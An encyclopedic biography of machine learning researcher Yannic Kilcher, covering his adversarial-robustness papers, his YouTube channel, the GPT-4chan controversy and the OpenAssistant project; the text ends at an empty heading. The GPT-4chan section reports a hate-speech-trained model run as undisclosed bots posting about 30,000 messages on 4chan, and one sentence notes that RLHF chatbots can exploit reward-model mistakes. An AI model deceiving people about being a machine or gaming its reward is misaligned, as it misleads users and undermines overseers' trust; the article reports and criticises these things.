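# Yannic Kilcher: machine learning researcher, YouTuber and co-founder of DeepJudge

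## Kilcher's career in outline and his doctoral research at ETH Zurich

Yannic Kilcher is a Swiss machine learning researcher who became known for YouTube videos explaining research papers. He published his first papers in 2016. In 2019, he and two colleagues at ETH Zurich published a method for detecting manipulated images at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. He completed his doctorate in 2021. In June 2022, he released GPT-4chan, a text generator trained on posts from the forum 4chan. The paper on OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project he helped lead, appeared in 2023. He also co-founded DeepJudge, a legal software company, and became its chief technology officer.

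Nearly all of this work concerns neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on examples. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which also lets it write text. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data to change how it behaves. Language models dominate Kilcher's later career, but his best-documented doctoral work is about image classifiers, which are networks that score every label on a fixed list for a given picture and choose the label with the highest score.

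### The doctorate and the time at Google

Kilcher worked in Thomas Hofmann's Data Analytics Lab. Hofmann was a director of engineering at Google from 2006 and left in early 2014 to take up a chair at ETH, according to ELLIS Alicante's profile page, *Thomas Hoffmann* (sic). He co-authored both papers described at length below.

The bibliography page *Yannic Kilcher* lists his thesis under 2021. The thesis is about using adversarial techniques to explore latent spaces, the internal coordinates in which a network represents its data. The same page lists at least 20 publications between 2016 and 2023, but four papers appear twice, once as a preprint and once in a journal or conference volume, which leaves fifteen papers and the thesis.

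In an undated DeepJudge staff interview, Kilcher says his doctorate covered the robustness of deep networks, language processing, generative models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. DeepJudge also says that he and its other founders have worked at Google, but gives no dates or job title for him.

### *The Odds are Odd*: detecting manipulated images

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. For example, a classifier might label an altered picture of a dog "cat", although people still see a dog. By 2019 the standard remedy was adversarial training, which adds such altered images to the training data with their correct labels. It helps less against new attacks than against those used in training. Other researchers tried to detect and reject altered inputs, with poor results. In 2017 Carlini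 and Wagner, two specialists in such attacks, examined ten detectors and considered all but one completely broken.

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposed a new detector for manipulated images. Kilcher and Kevin Roth, a colleague in the same department, contributed equally to the paper. The detector uses random noise as a probe. If someone has tuned an image precisely to fool a network, a little noise should spoil the tuning, and the network's scores should drift back towards the true label, whereas an unaltered image has no hidden label for its scores to drift towards.

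To turn this into a test, write $f_z(x)$ for the score that the network gives to label $z$ on input $x$, and let $y$ be the label with the highest score. The gap between a rival label and the winner is $f_{y,z}(x) = f_z(x) - f_y(x)$, which is negative as long as $y$ leads. Now add random noise $\eta$ to the image and see how far the gap moves:

$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = f_{y,z}(x+\eta) - f_{y,z}(x)$$

These raw shifts are hard to compare, because a network confuses some pairs of labels (cat and dog, say) more readily than others. Roth and colleagues therefore measured, on ordinary training images, the average shift $\mu_{y,z}$ and its standard deviation $\sigma_{y,z}$ for every pair. Subtracting the first and dividing by the second puts all pairs on one scale:

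$$\bar{g}_{y,z}(x,\eta) = \frac{g_{y,z}(x,\eta) - \mu_{y,z}}{\sigma_{y,z}}$$

The average of this quantity over many draws of noise is the test statistic, $\bar{g}_{y,z}(x)$. Each pair of labels has a threshold $\tau_{y,z}$, chosen to keep false alarms on clean images down to a rate such as 1%. The detector flags an image if at least one rival label reaches its threshold:

$$\max_{z \neq y}\{\bar{g}_{y,z}(x) - \tau_{y,z}\} \geq 0$$

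In an invented example, an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that the network scores it 9 for "cat", 6 for "dog" and 1 for "lorry". Averaging over many noisy copies of the altered photograph changes the scores to 7.5, 7.0 and 1.2.

| Rival label (invented figures) | Gap to "cat" | Gap with noise | Shift | Usual shift | Standard deviation | Standardised shift | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
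| Dog | −3.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Lorry | −8.0 | −6.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

"Dog" passes its threshold, so the detector flags the image. "Cat" still has the highest score on the noisy copies, so adding noise and taking the network's new answer would not have corrected the error. Roth and colleagues found the same in their experiments, where noise raised the probability of the true label faster than that of any other, but generally not enough to make it the top label. Because the direction of the shift is informative, it also suggests a correction: replace the network's answer with the label that exceeds its threshold by most, here "dog". For their main results on correction, they used a refinement of this method, a small second classifier trained on the standardised shifts.

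One explanation for this behaviour is the way a network's last layer scores labels. It weights the same internal features differently for each label, so pushing an image from "dog" to "cat" means moving its features along one line, the difference between the two sets of weights. Roth and colleagues found that attacks move the features much further than random noise of the same size does, and in a direction much more closely aligned with that line. They also tested whether attacked images change label more easily because they sit closer to the border between two labels, but the average distance to the nearest border was larger for attacked images (0.37) than for natural ones (0.27). When they mapped the surroundings of an attacked image, they found it in a narrow cone with the true label on all sides.

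They acknowledged that one step in the argument was still a conjecture, namely that common attacks produce changes that fit the particular image too closely to survive noise.

On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, the attack cut the accuracy of Roth and colleagues' best network from 96.2% to 2.6% by changing each pixel by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale. The detector caught 99% of the attacked images, with false alarms on under 1% of clean ones. After correction, the network classified 96% of clean images and 92% of attacked images correctly. The same type of network scored 87.3% and 55.2% after adversarial training. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the detector caught between 99.6% and 99.9% of attacked images across five networks, with false alarm rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. Roth and colleagues tested correction only on CIFAR10 because of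 the computation it required.

### The attacker who knows the defence

All those figures are for an attacker who does not know that the detector exists. Security researchers usually follow the old principle that the enemy knows the system. Roth and colleagues wrote in their introduction that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector".

Roth and colleagues' own experiment supports a weaker claim. They built an informed attacker, which looked for alterations that would survive the detector's noise. Against this attacker, detection on the best CIFAR10 network dropped to 71.4% and false alarms rose to 4.5%. Accuracy on attacked images after correction was 56.0%. This was still far better than the one detector that Carlini and Wagner had spared, which caught about 2% in a comparable test. But the result depends on how strong the attacker was, and Roth and colleagues had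 designed it themselves.

Within the year, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) published a better attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?*. They first confirmed the original finding that, with enough noise, the test caught over 96% of CIFAR10 images altered by a standard attack, at a false alarm rate of 1%. They then made altered images whose scores resembled those of ordinary images, both with and without noise. The test caught at most 2.2% of these, even with its threshold loosened to allow 5% false alarms. At that setting it flagged clean images more often than altered ones, so it did worse than random flagging.

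The defence relied too heavily on the conjecture in the middle of its argument. Fragility under noise turned out to be a result of the attack methods then in use. Neither adversarial examples nor accurate classification requires it, so an attacker can remove it and still fool the network. The new images no longer showed the drift towards the true label or the cone.

Hosseini and colleagues also tried to save the approach. They trained a separate network to detect attacked images from the scores, including images of the new kind, and it caught 62.7% of them. When they attacked that network too, the rate fell to 1.7%, and repeating the cycle of attack and retraining left it at 2.9%. They concluded that score statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. That conclusion is broad, since they tested one network on one set of small images and did not repeat the ImageNet experiments,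 but the results are enough to overturn the claim that an informed attacker cannot evade the test.

The defence is still of some use against weaker attackers. *Black-box* attackers cannot see inside a model. They can only send it inputs and study its answers, typically to train a copy on which to prepare their attack. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a comparison of recent defences, found that the detector's average improvement over an undefended model against such attackers was 19.3% on CIFAR-10 and 2.32% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Part of the benefit on CIFAR-10 may arise because attackers cannot use rejected inputs to train the copy. This works only where the detector is accurate and does little harm to performance on clean images.

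### Adversarial training and operator norms

The trio's other main paper, *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), examines how adversarial training, an older and more robust defense than detection, affects a network. It appeared in the 2020 proceedings of NeurIPS, another leading conference in the field.

Very close to a given image $x$, the networks they studied behave like a linear map: double a small change to the image and the change in the scores doubles too. The Jacobian, $J_f(x)$, is the table of numbers that describes this map. Changes in some directions hardly affect the scores, while equally small changes in other directions affect them a great deal. The operator norm is the largest such effect:

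$$\|J_f(x)\|_{p,q} = \max_{\|v\|_p = 1} \|J_f(x)\,v\|_q$$

Here $v$ is a change to the image of size 1, and $p$ and $q$ specify how to measure size for the input and the output. In another invented example, if a change of size 1 moves the scores by 8 in the worst direction and by at most 2 in all directions at right angles to it, the operator norm is 8, and an attacker would choose the worst direction.

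Regularization adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises in order to discourage an unwanted property of the network, here a large operator norm. Roth and colleagues proved that a certain kind of adversarial training is equivalent to imposing this penalty. The attacker in that training looks for the small change, measured by $p$, that moves the scores as far as possible, measured by $q$.

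The proof relies on a similarity between attack algorithms and the power method, which mathematicians have long used to find the direction in which a linear map stretches most. To find a damaging change to an image, an attack algorithm passes a trial change forward through the network to find which scores move, passes the result backward to find which changes to the image would move them further, and repeats. The power method uses the same forward and backward steps. Searching for the worst attack is therefore the same calculation as computing the norm, so training against that attack penalises the norm.

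The title calls the penalty "data-dependent" because it acts only around actual examples. Earlier penalties multiplied together a bound for each layer of the network, limiting its sensitivity to every possible input. Such a bound can be very loose. A global penalty also discourages a classifier from changing its answer sharply in regions where no real pictures lie, even though a good classifier should do this somewhere between the cats and the dogs.

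The equivalence applies to networks built from piecewise linear parts and relies on a linear description that is exact only for changes small enough to stay within one piece. It also assumes an attacker who maximises the distance between clean and altered scores, whereas many attacks in practice maximise the classification error. Roth and colleagues therefore added experiments on common network designs. Adversarial alterations lined up with the directions of greatest stretch, and adversarial training reduced the stretching. Both adversarial training and the explicit penalty also made networks markedly more linear around the data than ordinary training does. This contribution is more modest than an unbeatable detector but safer, because a new attack does not invalidate an explanation of why a defence works.

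### Other papers

Kilcher's remaining papers cover a wide range of topics. The two from 2016 have little to do with his thesis. One is about identifying bird species from sound recordings, and the other is about speeding up a family of training algorithms with random projections, a way of compressing large tables of numbers.

From 2017 he worked mostly on generative models, networks that produce new data such as images. Such a model turns a random point in a latent space into a picture. *Generator Reversal* and *Flexible Prior Distributions for Deep Generative Models*, both from 2017, deal with training these networks, the second with the distribution from which the random points are drawn. *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2018, examines a popular demonstration in which one picture gradually changes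 into another as the starting point moves along a straight line between two points in the latent space. In a space of many dimensions, points drawn from the usual bell-shaped distribution nearly all lie at about the same distance from the centre, so a straight line between two of them passes closer to the centre, through a region where the network has had almost no training.

Two more papers concern generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one network produces fakes while a second learns to tell them from real data. *Parametrizing filters of a CNN with a GAN* (2017) uses a GAN to generate an image classifier's filters, the small patterns it uses to scan a picture. *Generative Minimization Networks* (2021) is an attempt to replace the contest between the two networks, which makes GANs hard to train, with an ordinary minimisation problem.

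Kilcher's first paper on adversarial attacks, written with Hofmann in 2017, predates his work with Roth. *The best defense is a good offense* addresses black-box attackers who train a copy of a model on its answers. The subtitle describes the defense as "predicting slightly wrong labels". The model's answers contain small errors that make them poor training data for the copy.

The first paper on language in the list is *Meta Answering for Machine Reading* (2019), about programs that answer questions from a text. *How does BERT capture semantics?* (2020) examines how BERT, a language model from Google, handles words with several meanings. *Boosting Search Engines with Interactive Agents*, which appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal the following year, is about whether machines can learn to use a search engine as an interactive tool, according to the opening of its abstract on DeepAI's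 profile page, *Yannic Kilcher*. The paper's agents learn to change a query and try again when the results are poor, as a person would. Of his academic subjects, this is the closest to the work of DeepJudge, whose software finds documents for lawyers.

The last of the research papers, *FIGARO*, appeared as a preprint in 2022 and at ICLR in 2023. It describes a system that generates symbolic music, meaning notes as in a score rather than recorded sound. The system is designed to let the user control the piece through features a musician would recognise, which it combines with others it has learned from data.

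## The YouTube channel, Machine Learning Street Talk and GPT-4chan

Kilcher posted his first videos about research papers in 2017, while he was a doctoral student. He had to read some obscure papers about planning in reinforcement learning and thought that making a video would force him to understand them properly and might help the next person who had to read them. He tells this story in an undated DagsHub podcast interview, *Simplifying Complex Ideas with Yannic Kilcher*. For a long time he posted irregularly and got perhaps 100 views. The channel grew quickly in 2019 and 2020.

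YouTube already had many machine learning videos for beginners, and conferences put their talks online for researchers. Kilcher saw little for people in between, who had finished a degree and wanted to follow current research. In *AMA with Yannic Kilcher, ML & AI Content Creator*, a question-and-answer session on the forum of the software company Weights & Biases, he wrote that he had never imagined having more than 20 subscribers.

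He started uploading regularly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when he had more time. He admired YouTubers such as PewDiePie and Casey Neistat, who had posted every day, and tried to do the same while working on his doctorate. He attributes the channel's growth partly to the number of videos and partly to an audience stuck at home.

### How the paper videos work

One of Kilcher's first popular videos was about *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. The transformer's central mechanism is attention. To process a word, the network compares it with other words in the text, weights each by relevance, and mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights. In "The cat slept because it was tired", a trained network can give "cat" a large weight when processing "it".

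Kilcher opened the paper in Adobe Acrobat Reader, drew on it with the pencil tool and kept the thumbnail YouTube picked. He calls the result a "crappy video", but people still return to it to learn how transformers work.

In the later paper videos, Kilcher also explains a paper without showing his face. He reads a paper until he understands it, which can take two readings or six, and prefers to sleep before recording because he finds the explanation then flows better. He records without a script, mostly in a single take. He chooses papers that interest him, saving a few dozen a week for a closer look and rejecting most of them after the title, the abstract and the first figure. DagsHub's chief executive, who interviewed him, had discovered the channel while trying to reproduce a paper on a successor to the transformer. He said that the main idea of a paper is often buried in detail, and that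 after watching Kilcher explain only the idea, he could go back to the paper and follow it.

Kilcher does not normally implement the methods he reviews, because it would take too long. He has done so only a few times, when he was sure that a paper was wrong and could show it in under half an hour. His videos can therefore explain a method and question the argument for it, but they are not independent tests of the results.

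Kilcher advises anyone who needs to rely on a method to implement it themselves, and warns that they will often fail to match the published performance. He thinks few researchers invent their numbers, and that more often they keep adjusting the settings and random starting points until their method beats the others. Requiring them to publish their code does not solve this, because rerunning it produces the same inflated result. He trusts researchers telling one another what worked for them more than he trusts conference peer review.

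### News, interviews and Machine Learning Street Talk

Kilcher also makes news videos for the channel, for which he collects items during the week, sorts them and gives his opinion freely. In other videos he reviews papers with their authors. The Gradient's podcast episode *Yannic Kilcher on Being an AI Researcher and Educator* also lists programming, the AI community and the effects of AI on society among his subjects.

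Kilcher started wearing sunglasses when he began to appear on camera more often. Deepfakes, computer-generated imitations of real people, were becoming convincing for anyone with many hours of recordings online, and he hoped to make his face a little harder to copy. He now considers the precaution futile, since thirty seconds of video are enough to make a deepfake, but the glasses have become his trademark.

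Machine Learning Street Talk, an interview show with influential machine learning researchers, began at around the same time. Kilcher co-hosted it with Tim Scarfe and others. At the time of the Weights & Biases session, he was still a co-host and already DeepJudge's chief technology officer.

### GPT-4chan

Kilcher published his most controversial video on 3 June 2022. It was about a language model he had trained to imitate users of /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where many posts are racist, antisemitic or misogynistic.

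The training data came from *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, in which Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) published 134.5 million posts written on the board between June 2016 and November 2019. They intended the collection for research on 4chan, which permanently deletes old posts. Kilcher used it to fine-tune GPT-J, an open language model from a collective of independent researchers. OpenAI's better-known GPT-3 had safeguards against this kind of use.

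The most detailed account of what followed is *Lessons from the GPT-4Chan Controversy*, a 2022 essay in The Gradient by Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford. Kurenkov had criticised Kilcher on Twitter during the dispute, but he recommends Kilcher's videos about research papers. From messages on Kilcher's public Discord server, he established that the project took about three months. The original plan was to have the model post on 4chan as a kind of Turing test, to see whether people would take it for a human, and to write a paper about it. Kilcher dropped the paper but went ahead with the posting.

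He started with one bot and disguised its location so that it appeared to post from the Seychelles. Users noticed how often posts came from this small island country. Some suspected a bot, others a government agent or a whole team. According to a newsletter from Brookings, a Washington think tank, some thought the bot was human because it mentioned a girlfriend. The best clue that it was a bot was its many empty replies. Real users often post a picture without text, and the model had learned to leave out the text but could not post pictures.

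Kilcher switched the bot off after 48 hours. The Next Web, citing his video, reported that nine more bots had been running unnoticed for the last 24 of those hours. Together the bots had posted more than 15,000 replies, over 10% of everything on the board that day. He then improved them and ran them for another day, bringing the total to more than 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads. These figures are his own. He never told the board's users that they were talking to a program.

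In his Reddit announcement, *This is the worst AI ever*, Kilcher linked to the model, the code for running it and a website where anyone could try it. He did not publish the bots' code, and he asked researchers who wanted their conversation logs to contact him. The model's documentation warned that it would probably produce hate speech and strongly advised against using it in the real world without strict limits. By mid-June the video had 143,000 views, making it the fifth most viewed on his channel. He did not run advertising on it.

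### The truthfulness score

Kilcher also reported that GPT-4chan had scored higher than GPT-3 and the original GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. He said in the video that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model".

Kurenkov found that the score could be explained without GPT-4chan being more truthful. Part of the test is multiple choice, with popular false beliefs among the options, and models that have absorbed those beliefs from the internet do worse than random guessing. In a hypothetical test with four options per question, guessing would score 25%, while a model that tends to pick the myth might score 20%. If further training made that model answer at random instead, its score would rise to 25%, although it had learned nothing true. GPT-4chan still scored below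 random guessing, but closer to it than the other models. Kurenkov expected that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings of characters would have raised the score even more.

GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write its own answers. But the test counts an answer as truthful if it states nothing false, so an irrelevant reply can pass. The grader was a language model, and posts in the style of 4chan were probably unlike the answers it was trained on.

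Kilcher replied that the flaw in the test was his point. He told a reporter for Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) that his results had "exposed weaknesses in current benchmarks". Kurenkov knew of no place where Kilcher had explained the score that way, and on 5 June Kilcher was still citing the score on Twitter as a merit of the model. However, Mellor (2022) reported in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* that Kilcher had admitted the test's shortcomings. Whatever he intended, the criticism of the test is sound. Annette Vee, a scholar of writing at the University of Pittsburgh, accepted it in *Automated Trolling* (2022) as a legitimate contribution to AI research. But Kilcher could have made this criticism using only the model and the test, without posting anything on 4chan.

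### Hugging Face's response

Kilcher contacted Hugging Face, a website where people share trained models, before uploading the model there. Lewis Tunstall, speaking for the company, said that a feature for restricting access was not ready at the time and that "we probably should have asked him to delay the release".

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, drew attention to the model on the day the video appeared. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, at first decided to keep it online because Kilcher had clearly warned of its problems and it could help researchers study the risks of such models. The company disabled only the tool for trying the model on its page. On 7 June it introduced a hastily built version of the access restriction, and soon afterwards it blocked downloads. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times,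 and several had posted copies elsewhere.

Delangue called the posting on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would probably have tried to discourage it if Kilcher had asked. Tunstall was talking about the upload, so the two statements don't contradict each other.

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a later legal study by Gorwa and Veale, examines the episode from the platform's side. Sites such as Hugging Face make models easy to use for hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom may use them harmfully or illegally. The sites must decide what to host, as social networks do with posts. Hugging Face's chief executive made the decision about GPT-4chan himself on a public discussion page, which is unusual in content moderation.

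### Experimenting on people without their consent

Oakden-Rayner objected to having the model post on 4chan, which she described as an experiment on people without their knowledge, consent or any oversight. She did not object to training a model on 4chan and testing it. She wrote that many of the forum's users were teenagers, that such sites were known to radicalise people, and that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment.

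Kilcher answered that he was not acting as an academic. "I'm a YouTuber and this is a prank and light-hearted trolling," he told Vice. He had limited the time and the number of posts, and he considered his bots milder than the board's human users. He told The Verge that people on /pol/ expect both bots and bad language, and that the bots' only effect was to make them wonder about the user from the Seychelles (*YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile with entirely predictable results*, 2022).

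Vee points out that Kilcher worked outside any institution, so no ethics board had authority over him. But she also considers the deception a clear violation of the standards such boards apply, and those standards protect people no matter who is experimenting on them. It is also hard to call the project a mere prank, given the plan for a paper and the offer of logs to researchers. As for the effect on users, Kilcher said in the video that they were still discussing the consequences of having AIs on the site, and Mellor reported that users kept accusing one another of being bots after Kilcher had removed his.

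Other critics worried about how the posts might affect readers. Roman Ring, an engineer at the AI company DeepMind, argued that they had reinforced the board's shared opinions and might have pushed someone "over the edge". Kilcher asked repeatedly for one concrete case of harm, or even a likely one that people could not have caused with existing models or a simple script. Nobody produced one, which proves little because a single reader's radicalisation would be almost impossible to trace to particular anonymous posts. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, told Vice that the demand missed the point because people should avoid foreseeable harm before anyone can document it.

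Kilcher had some idea how people would react. Kurenkov found that the group on Kilcher's Discord server had to some extent expected criticism from AI ethics researchers, whom Kilcher had often criticised. Kurenkov saw no discussion of possible harms in the server's text channel, but acknowledged that people might have discussed them in voice calls. On 7 June Kilcher tweeted that "AI Ethics people" were just angry because he had tricked them with a joke link. When Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages after criticising him, Kilcher condemned the messages.

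He also expressed some regret to The Verge, saying that if he had to criticise himself, it would mostly be for starting the project. He said he could have spent the time on something equally influential with a "much more positive community-outcome", and would focus on such work from then on.

### The petition

On 21 June, Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang and Stanford political scientist Rob Reich published the statement *Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan*. By 5 July it had 360 signatures, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. Signatories came from universities and companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Liang accepted that researchers can have good scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it. The statement said that Kilcher had no such aim, that his action "does not meet any test of reasonableness"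 and that it deserved censure.

Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* objected to so many people condemning one independent researcher. Vee pointed out that the signatories spoke for "the AI community" while acknowledging that it lacked agreed norms for releasing language models. Free models, data and courses had allowed many people outside universities and large companies to do AI research, and it was unclear who could set rules for all of them. She also asked how much responsibility lay with others who had contributed, such as the researchers who collected the posts and the site that hosted the model. That is a fair question, though none of them had decided to post 30,000 messages on 4chan.

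### Kilcher's case for open release

The other main objection was to the model's release. Arthur Holland Michel, a writer on AI for the International Committee of the Red Cross, pointed out that one person had been able to post 30,000 comments in a few days, and asked what a hundred people working together could do. Kilcher replied that the model was hard to steer towards a particular target and that he had kept back the code for the bots, which was the hard part of the engineering. Most websites also require users to log in, which his method of posting could not handle. He had published the model so that others could reproduce his results.

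In a tweet on 8 June 2022, he wrote that the effect of more information is "never exactly zero", but he doubted that it was significant in this case. His argument depends on how much a release adds to the tools people already have. It has some force here because GPT-J and the 4chan posts were both public, so a competent programmer could have built the same model. He made a related case for openness in the DagsHub interview. He praised the field's habit of publishing early and discussing results in public, because other people then try out the methods and share what they find.

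Kurenkov answers this best, arguing that many people who can write a simple bot cannot fine-tune a language model, and that Kilcher had done that part for them. Researchers did not need a public download. Kilcher could have asked them to write to him for the model, as he did for the logs, and ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech for training detection software, already required users to fill in a form. Such a restriction has to be in place before publication. By the time Hugging Face blocked the downloads, links to other copies were circulating on Twitter, Reddit and Kilcher's Discord server.

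## Building the open chatbot OpenAssistant with volunteers

OpenAssistant was a project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released at the end of November 2022. OpenAI kept the model and its training data private. According to RepositoryStats' *LAION-AI / Open-Assistant*, the project's code repository dates from 13 December 2022, six months after GPT-4chan. An early page, LAION's *Open Replication of ChatGPT*, invited people to join through Kilcher's and LAION's Discord servers.

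LAION is a non-profit association that publishes open data and models for AI research. Its founders include Christoph Schuhmann, who leads the organisation, and Jenia Jitsev, who runs a laboratory at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, according to LAION's *The network*. It had become known for its image data. Helmholtz's *artificial intelligence for all* (2023) credits it with the largest openly accessible collection of images paired with text. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *LAION Roars*, the founder of Stability AI used two billion of those images to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

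A chatbot needs a different kind of data. OpenAI had described its method earlier in 2022 in a paper on InstructGPT, a language model it had fine-tuned on human feedback data, meaning replies that people had written, rated or ranked. In Super Data Science Podcast's *SDS 733* (2023), Kilcher said that open-source developers lacked good base models and, above all, this data. Some were already using ChatGPT to write training examples for other models, but the founders of OpenAssistant wanted people to write them.

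### Who led the project

Kilcher, Schuhmann, Andreas Köpf and Huu Nguyen co-founded the project. In *We Need Your Help!*, their February 2023 appeal for volunteers, only Köpf has the additional title of team lead. ETH Zurich's record of the project's paper, *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023), lists eighteen authors, with Köpf first and Kilcher second. According to a note in the paper, the two contributed equally. Schuhmann and Nguyen are also authors.

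Kilcher told the Super Data Science Podcast that he was "mostly the noisemaker" and that others had done considerably more work. Publicity mattered more for OpenAssistant than for most software projects, because the data had to come from thousands of strangers, and Kilcher already had a large audience. He also did some of the engineering. In a coding session posted on LAION's project blog, he worked on the software that sends a model's reply to the user's screen word by word.

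More than 20 developers, data specialists and moderators worked on the project, according to The Decoder. Hugging Face contributed computing power and staff time. One of its contributors was Lewis Tunstall, who had spoken for the company about GPT-4chan. Köpf and colleagues credit the company Redmond AI with the computing power for training, but Heise's article *OpenAssistant*, citing the model descriptions, says it came mainly from Stability AI.

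### How volunteers wrote the conversations

The volunteers wrote both sides of each conversation on a website, as either the "prompter", who plays the user, or the "assistant". Several people could reply to the same message, so a conversation branched into a tree with the opening prompt as its root. Any path from the root to a later message is a complete conversation, called a thread.

Volunteers contributed to conversations on the site one task at a time: writing an opening prompt, replying as the assistant or the prompter, labeling a message, or ranking several replies. If a volunteer left after one task, the project kept the work, and someone else could continue the conversation tree.

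Volunteers liked writing opening prompts, so the site received more than they could answer, and a lottery chose which ones to continue. If a prompt such as "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?" was drawn, several volunteers rated its quality and checked it for spam, private information, hate speech and sexual content. A prompt that failed this review went no further.

After the jumper question passes, three volunteers reply as the assistant. One suggests wool detergent, one salt and one diluted vinegar. Under the guidelines, they must give only information they can verify, warn of dangers and not paste in text from ChatGPT. Other volunteers label the three replies. Then someone playing the prompter writes under the detergent reply, "The stain is a week old. Will that still work?" Someone else asks a different question under the salt reply, and the two branches continue separately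 until the conversation tree reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of messages.

Volunteers also rank competing replies, and the project must combine their rankings into one. This can be harder than it sounds. Imagine that seven people rank the three replies:

| Volunteers (invented) | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Detergent | Salt | Vinegar |
| 2 | Salt | Vinegar | Detergent |
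| 2 | Vinegar | Detergent | Salt |

Detergent beats salt by five votes to two, salt beats vinegar by five to two, and vinegar beats detergent by four to three, so the majorities form a circle. Köpf and colleagues used a voting method called ranked pairs, which accepts the strongest preferences first and skips any that would complete a circle. It accepts the two five-vote majorities and skips the four-vote one, so the final order is detergent, salt, vinegar.

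The last release of the data shows how many trees reached each stage. These are the counts from OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*:

| State of the tree | Number of trees |
|---|---|
| Waiting in the lottery | 44,550 |
| Opening prompt under review | 4,319 |
| Growing | 3,102 |
| Waiting for rankings | 20 |
| Complete | 13,854 |
| Stopped for low quality | 1,708 |
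| Stopped by a moderator | 3,089 |

### Points, reports and moderators

Volunteers earned points for their tasks and competed on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Replying as the assistant earned more than writing a prompt, because a good answer often took research. Many of the points came later, when other people reviewed the work. A volunteer gained points if others ranked their reply highly, and could lose points if others marked it as spam.

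The site automatically removed a message if several users flagged it as spam. Users could also report messages to the volunteer moderators, who were far fewer than the users. A second leaderboard, the "Trollboard", showed the moderators which users had the most reports, negative labels and down-votes. Moderators could delete a single message or everything a user had written.

To check the results of moderation, Köpf and colleagues ran Detoxify, a program that estimates how toxic a text is, on 74,781 messages. The average score was 4.6% for deleted messages and 1.0% for those that stayed. Moderation had therefore removed the more toxic material, but 4.6% is still low. Moderators also deleted messages for factual errors or bad grammar, which a toxicity filter would not catch, and deleting a message removed every reply beneath it.

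### The dataset

The first release, in April 2023, contained 161,443 messages in 66,497 trees and 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings, from over 13,500 volunteers. Kilcher's announcement, LAION's *open assistant released* (2023), cites more than 600,000 "human-generated data points", which must include ratings as well as messages.

Only 10,968 conversation trees were complete, and they held 92,365 messages. Another 52,159 trees, over three quarters of the total, contained only an unanswered opening prompt. A further 8,576 messages came from language models, but they are labelled as synthetic, so users can filter them out.

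Most of the OpenAssistant data is in English or Spanish. Köpf and colleagues attribute the English to the project's origins in the English-speaking open-source community, and the Spanish to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning. The balance hardly changed later. In the complete trees of the final release, the two languages account for 69% of the messages, while Swedish and Bengali have one message each.

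A small number of very active users wrote a large share of the messages, so the data disproportionately reflects their interests and values. Some users may also have used automated tools to write their entries, despite the rules. Of the 226 people who answered a survey, 201 were men and 10 were women. The project advertised the survey on its Discord server, so the results may not represent the other volunteers well. Among respondents, 94% were glad to have contributed, although 40% found the tasks repetitive.

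### Training on human feedback

A base model trained only to predict text does not reliably answer questions. Given the question about the jumper, it might continue with three more questions about laundry, because lists of questions are common on the internet. The InstructGPT method, which OpenAssistant followed, corrects this in three stages.

In the first stage, developers fine-tune the model on conversations in which people wrote the assistant's replies. The model learns to imitate these replies by predicting the answer that follows a question. This stage uses the threads in the trees.

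The second stage uses the rankings. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to give each reply a score $r$ that agrees with people's preferences. In the usual form of this training, the difference between two scores sets the predicted probability that a person prefers reply $A$ to reply $B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the detergent reply scores 2.0 and the vinegar reply 0.5, the formula gives an 82% probability that the detergent reply ranks higher. When the volunteers rank detergent above vinegar, training pushes the two scores further apart.

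In the third stage, the chatbot writes new replies and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. This lets the chatbot learn from replies that no person has read, but it may also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

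The chatbots in the April release had gone through only the first stage. The project built them on two families of base models: Pythia, from the group that had made GPT-J, and Meta's LLaMA, whose licence prohibited commercial use. The largest had 30 billion weights. The team also released reward models but was still working on the third stage.

### The comparison with ChatGPT

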